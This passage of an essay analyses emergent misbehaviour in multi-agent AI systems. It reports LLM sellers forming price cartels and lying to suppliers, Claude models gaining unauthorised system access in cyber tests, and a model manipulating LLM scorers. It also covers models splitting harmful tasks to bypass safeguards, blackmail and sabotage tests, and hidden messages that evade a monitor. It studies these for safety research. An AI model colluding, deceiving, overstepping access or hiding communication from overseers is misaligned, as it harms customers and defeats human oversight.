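| Box surfing | Seekers score when they see a hider | Ramp defence would be the last stage | Seekers rode boxes to the shelters | Agents could move a box while standing on it | Very long training | Hiders locked the boxes, with partial success |
| Guarding food | Hiders lose points when seekers collect food | A fort around the food | Hiders walled in the motionless seekers | No rule against pushing them | A side experiment | Nothing; a penalty slowed it |
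| Wrestling | Beating a fixed opponent | Some attack would work | A blocker lay down and the runner fell over | The runner had not practised against such postures | Researchers trained an attacker | Retraining, until the next attacker |
| Go | Beating a fixed KataGo | Some attack would work | A weak player captured large rings | Such rings are rare in normal games | Researchers trained an attacker | Extra training, until the next attacker |
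| Haggling | Value of the items won | Deceptive messages might pay | Agents feigned interest in worthless items | Players couldn't see each other's values | Reading the conversations | No remedy reported |
| Commons | Apples collected | Overharvesting | Overharvesting, then recovery as agents shot rivals | Slow regrowth and a time-out beam | Separate measures of peace and sustainability | Disabling the beam prevented the recovery |
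| Taxes | Coins, less the cost of labour | Strategic responses to high rates | Workers alternated high and low incomes | Tax rates that fell at high incomes | Comparison with the tax on a steady income | Progressive rates |
| Q-learning sellers | Own profit | Experts disagreed | Prices far above the competitive level | Repeated play and incomplete learning | Calculated benchmarks and forced price cuts | Removing memory and foresight lowered prices |
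| German petrol stations | Not public | Scholars had warned of collusion | Margins rose where all local stations seemed to use software | Instant replies to price cuts | Public price data | Nothing so far |
| Language models as sellers | Long-run profit | Faster collusion than with Q-learning | High prices that depended on the prompt | General training and the prompt's wording | Calculated benchmarks | Damages and fines reduced it |
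| Vending machines | Final bank balance | Price wars | Cartels by e-mail and broken promises | Private messages, no penalties, knowledge of cartels | Reading e-mails and reasoning | Unclear; newer models formed none |

### Four causes

Box surfing came from a flaw in the environment's physics, and correcting it would remove the strategy without changing the rest of the game. The food trap is harder to classify because it doesn't rely on a physics error. A rule against pushing players who can't move would prevent it, but would also change the game.

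KataGo's trouble with rings came from a gap in what its training covered. Changing the rules of Go would not help, and more varied training helps only up to a point. A tester who only counts wins can miss such gaps, because the program as a whole can still play well. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, found that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games, has failures in its networks that its search hides.

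High prices and an empty commons can arise without a flaw or a gap. In the two-seller market, reasonably patient sellers could sustain the monopoly price as an equilibrium before anyone had trained an agent there. In the commons, each agent always gained by taking apples whose loss the others would share. More training doesn't remove an equilibrium and may make agents better at reaching it. Removing it requires a change to the game, such as what sellers can see or when they can set prices.

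The dispute over Q-learning is largely about which of these causes applies. Genuine collusion is an equilibrium, while spurious collusion comes from a gap in the agents' experience. More thorough learning would remove spurious collusion but could make genuine collusion more stable.

Language models carry over habits and knowledge from earlier training. In a small demonstration reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 on 120 invented documents, some in the style of news articles or scientific papers, which mentioned that certain phrases can manipulate language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score on a scale from 0 to 10. When the expected scorer was another language model, Llama 2 tried to manipulate it in 4% of cases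 and obtained scores of 1,000. It never tried this when the expected scorer was a person. When asked to aim for low scores instead, it adapted the trick and got −1,000, although the documents contained no example of that.

The model learned this trick from descriptions in its training data, without being rewarded for it, and used it when the task made it useful. A company that buys a finished model can't inspect all of the training data, so it may not know which tricks the model can use.

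Several causes can operate together. In the Vending-Bench Arena, the models had learned how cartels work, their instructions gave them an incentive to cheat, and nobody enforced the rules. The published games don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

### What a lone learner could also find

Altmann and colleagues define an emergent property by comparing the agents together with the agents one at a time:

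F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) ∧ … ∧ F(πₙ)

F is a requirement that a behaviour either meets or doesn't, π is the behaviour of the whole group, and π₁ to πₙ are the agents' individual policies. The two sides differ if, for instance, every agent meets the requirement alone but the group fails it. The commons case comes close to this, since a single agent learned to harvest sustainably while several agents emptied the map. It is not an exact example, because the agents that trained together learned different policies from the agent that trained alone.

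Other cases need another agent, but that agent does not have to be learning. The wrestling and Go attackers trained against frozen opponents, and the haggling agents practised with a fixed partner. The learning planner mattered because it produced the tax schedule, but a worker facing a fixed schedule would gain from alternating between high and low incomes even if no other worker did so.

A single agent learning alone could also find the flaw in the simulated physics that allows box surfing, if it had a reason to move while standing on a box. In hide-and-seek, the hiders gave the seekers that reason by locking the ramps away. Evolved creatures found a similar flaw without any opponent when they learned to jump by colliding with themselves.

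Collusion relies on sellers being able to threaten each other, so a single-player test can't reveal a cartel. But the same models can also deceive suppliers when they have no rivals, and a single-player test can catch that. In the most recent vending tests, the three models that formed no cartels all deceived their suppliers, and Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 also misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed.

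Agents can also be more dangerous together without learning anything from each other. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and others that divided harmful tasks between a strong model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with fewer. When the task was to produce vulnerable code, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Llama 2 with its safeguards bypassed each succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. The strong model handled the difficult parts that looked harmless, and the weak one did the parts the strong one would refuse. Safety tests of either model alone would have missed most of this ability.

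### What people had predicted

The hide-and-seek team provides the clearest record of wrong predictions. It made one about the last stage and one about the food, and both were specific enough to be plainly wrong.

Tacit collusion, by contrast, was a known possibility before the 2020 experiment. Hammond and colleagues cite earlier warnings, including one by Mehra in 2016 and one by Ezrachi and Stucke in 2017. It was more surprising that such a simple algorithm could collude, since Calvano's agents had only a table of numbers and a memory of one period.

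Even the simplicity had appeared before, in Waltman and Kaymak's simulated firms. The warnings about high prices have held up better than any particular explanation of how the algorithms produce those prices.

Altmann and colleagues use a classification by Fromm that links predictability to feedback. Systems with simple positive or negative feedback are predictable in principle, while systems with many kinds of feedback are not. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma belongs to the unpredictable group, but economists had worked out long before these experiments when cooperation can last in a repeated game. The designers did not foresee box surfing, even though it combined two simple actions they had written themselves. The complexity of the feedback therefore seems a poor guide to what people will foresee.

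Simple checks could have revealed some of these possibilities in advance. A tester who tried the grab action from every surface an agent can stand on would have found in minutes that a box can carry its rider, but not that seekers would need this after hundreds of millions of games. Arithmetic was enough to show that high prices can last and which way workers would game a known tax schedule, but not whether the pricing agents would ever reach high prices. No similar check would have worked for KataGo, because a tester would first have had to think of large rings. Training an attacker found them without anyone suggesting where to look.

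Anyone looking for price-fixing in the Arena would have had good reason to expect it from the set-up. Andon Labs built the underlying vending test to measure whether models can run a business coherently over a long period, so price-fixing wasn't its original subject.

What people could have foreseen also matters in law, because liability often depends on whether somebody failed to take reasonable care. Hammond and colleagues point out that if neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended a harm or should have expected it, perhaps neither is liable. There is little case law so far on what they should expect. Published experiments may gradually expand what they are expected to foresee, since a company that deploys a pricing agent today will find it harder to argue that nobody could have imagined high prices.

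### The argument for internalised values

Some people draw a larger conclusion from cases like these, namely that tests and rules can't be enough for capable agents. In its best form, the argument goes like this:

1. People train agents for tasks whose solutions they can't write down. As Altmann and colleagues observe, anyone who could fully specify the right behaviour could use that specification as the program. Some unanticipated behaviour is therefore part of the purpose.
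2. Designers write tests and rules for situations they can think of.
3. More capable agents find more strategies, and agents that adapt to one another keep creating new situations.
4. Some harmful strategies will therefore fall outside every test and rule.
5. In those situations, safety depends on the agent's own values, so it needs values that it will follow even when no instruction, test or penalty requires it. These are internalised values.

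The cases support the first four steps well. Box surfing surprised the environment's designers, and KataGo lost to new kinds of ring after it had trained against the first.

Simple probability adds to the difficulty. If a group of agents forms a cartel in a fraction f of its games, the chance of seeing none in n independent games is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

Agents that form a cartel in half of their games will get through four games without one about 6% of the time, so the four clean games in the September vending round are weak evidence by themselves. The formula also applies only to the kind of situation tested. Ten thousand clean games would be little evidence of how the agents would behave under different incentives.

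Events from summer 2026 show why the last step is attractive. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. An outside company had misconfigured its test environment, which gave the models unplanned internet access. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards for the tests. Without these barriers, much depended on what the models themselves were willing to do.

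But their values didn't prevent the harm either. Besides the security failure, Anthropic blames two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It had described both problems in earlier reports on its models. So the incident is evidence that better values would be useful, and that a developer can know about a weakness without having fixed it.

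### Agents without values, and faults with repairs

Most of the cases can't support the argument's last step, because the agents had no values to test. A hider learns which actions lead to reward and has no notion of fair play. A Q-learning seller has a table of expected profits that leaves out the effects on customers. KataGo would have misjudged the ring of stones even with perfect values. These cases show that designers overlook strategies, but they leave open whether an agent with good values would have declined to use them.

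Designers also repaired many individual faults once they knew about them, such as the missing boundary in hide-and-seek and KataGo's tendency to pass too early.

Fixes for language models can also carry over to new tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

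This works because somebody has already described the problem and built a test for it. For an unforeseen strategy, there is no description or test at first. In a simulation, the designers can let the strategy emerge, fix its cause and start again, but in a real market customers pay higher prices until the problem is fixed.

Rules don't always have to name the strategy, though. In Garra's experiment, the simulated damages depended on how high prices were, however the agents had raised them. That weakens the second step of the argument, because a rule about outcomes can cover strategies nobody has thought of. But such a rule only works if somebody can measure the outcome.

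The language models raise a different difficulty. Opus 5 named the Sherman Act and fixed prices anyway, so knowing a rule is not enough to make a model follow it. A supporter of the argument can reply that the model had learned about the law without internalising it. That may be right, but the argument can't be tested if every failure counts as proof that the values were missing. Testing it requires independent evidence that a model has internalised the values, such as good behaviour in situations very different from its training.

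### How far value training carries over

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of this kind in *Teaching Claude Why*. They start from the same problem as the argument and write that they can't list and train on every situation in which Claude might misbehave. Their tests give a model a goal in a fictional workplace and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training.

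| Added training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Declining similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining them with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | 3 million | 19% |

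Thousands of examples of the right action made surprisingly little difference when they contained little ethical reasoning. Examples of Claude advising people worked as well as the largest set of examples that closely imitated the test, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. In the advice examples, the person faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it, so the improvement had to carry over from giving advice to taking action. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal, since most of the benefit disappeared unless Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a published description of the values Anthropic wants the model to have.

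The advice also improved behaviour more than the imitations did on a broader set of audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on imitations of the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed, so a developer who looked only at that test would have thought the problem solved. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models.

In another experiment, training on texts about the constitution together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

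These results support the claim that values can carry over, but the vending machine case shows a limit. Kutasov and colleagues say they applied these techniques to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, including Opus 4.6, which organised the price agreement in February 2026. Training that made Claude much less willing to commit blackmail did not stop it from fixing prices. Opus 4.6 might have behaved worse without the training, but nobody ran that comparison in the Arena. It may also have seen a cartel among vending machines as a legitimate move in a game, a view that would be harder to hold about blackmail.

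The agents' names may have affected their behavior. In a test of research sabotage, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The Arena gave every agent a human pseudonym, which may have made the models less likely to act as Claude would and so weakened the effect of some of their training. This is speculation, but a simple experiment could test it.

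Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if its training encourages that. A company that trained a language model further on its own sales data, with profit as the reward, might therefore weaken the values the model learned in earlier training.

Good behaviour during training can also hide differences between models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the intended values before the usual training on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the documents, so the examples alone didn't determine what a model would do in a new situation.

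The most sceptical assessment, also from inside Anthropic, is Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), which says that alignment training often carries over poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov's team, who found large differences between training methods and tested only certain kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic's announcement of *Claude's new constitution* also says that the model's outputs might not always live up to the constitution.

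Opus 5.5's behavior was also mixed, since it refused to fix prices but lied to its suppliers. Price fixing and lying to suppliers are both dishonest dealing for profit, so a general value of fair dealing should have ruled out both.

### Values that serve whom?

Even values that carry over perfectly may not solve the problem in a market. Hammond and colleagues use "alignment" to mean that a system acts on the values and preferences of the person or company it works for. They argue that this isn't enough when several agents interact, because capable agents that are each aligned in this sense can still produce disastrous results together. For example, two pricing agents that act entirely on their owners' wishes have a strong incentive to keep prices high if those owners want profit.

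Being considerate towards other agents can make matters worse. Suppose each seller in Calvano's market maximised

own profit + w × rival's profit.

With w at 0, both would charge the competitive price of 1.47. With w at 1, each would weigh its rival's profit as heavily as its own, and both would charge the monopoly price of 1.92 without needing memory or threats. In the commons, weighing others' rewards in the same way would help preserve the apples.

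The sellers would have to give weight to customers' gains too, but it is hard to say how much. If they weighted those gains equally with profits, they would charge about what a unit costs and earn nothing, much like the GPT-5-mini sellers that followed an instruction not to collude. A more realistic goal would be to compete for profit within the law, but lawmakers would still have to define fair competition between algorithms.

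### Testing agents together

Hammond and colleagues write that developers test today's AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. They recommend tests with several agents, including varied and hostile partners. More of these tests existed by 2026, including the Arena and the markets with models from different companies, but they covered few of the possible combinations. With ten models available, a market with four sellers can have 715 line-ups. Different prompts, goals and information multiply that number, and the pricing experiments suggest that all three matter.

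Developers would also have to cooperate to test their models against one another. Hammond and colleagues expect concerns about commercial secrets to hinder this, and suggest that governments could help through their AI safety institutes. An attacker trained to find failures, like the one that beat KataGo, could search the combinations more efficiently than random sampling, though it would still miss some.

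Researchers must also be able to recognise a harmful strategy when it appears. In the Arena, they could read the e-mails and much of the models' reasoning, but reading models' reasoning may become less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

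Messages can also hide information. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, one model had to send another a secret inside harmless-looking text while an equally capable model monitored the exchange. GPT-4 succeeded without detection 26% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 18% of the time. If two sellers agreed on a price in this way, reading their e-mails might not expose the agreement. Researchers would have to study the prices, as they did with the Q-learning agents, which did not communicate.
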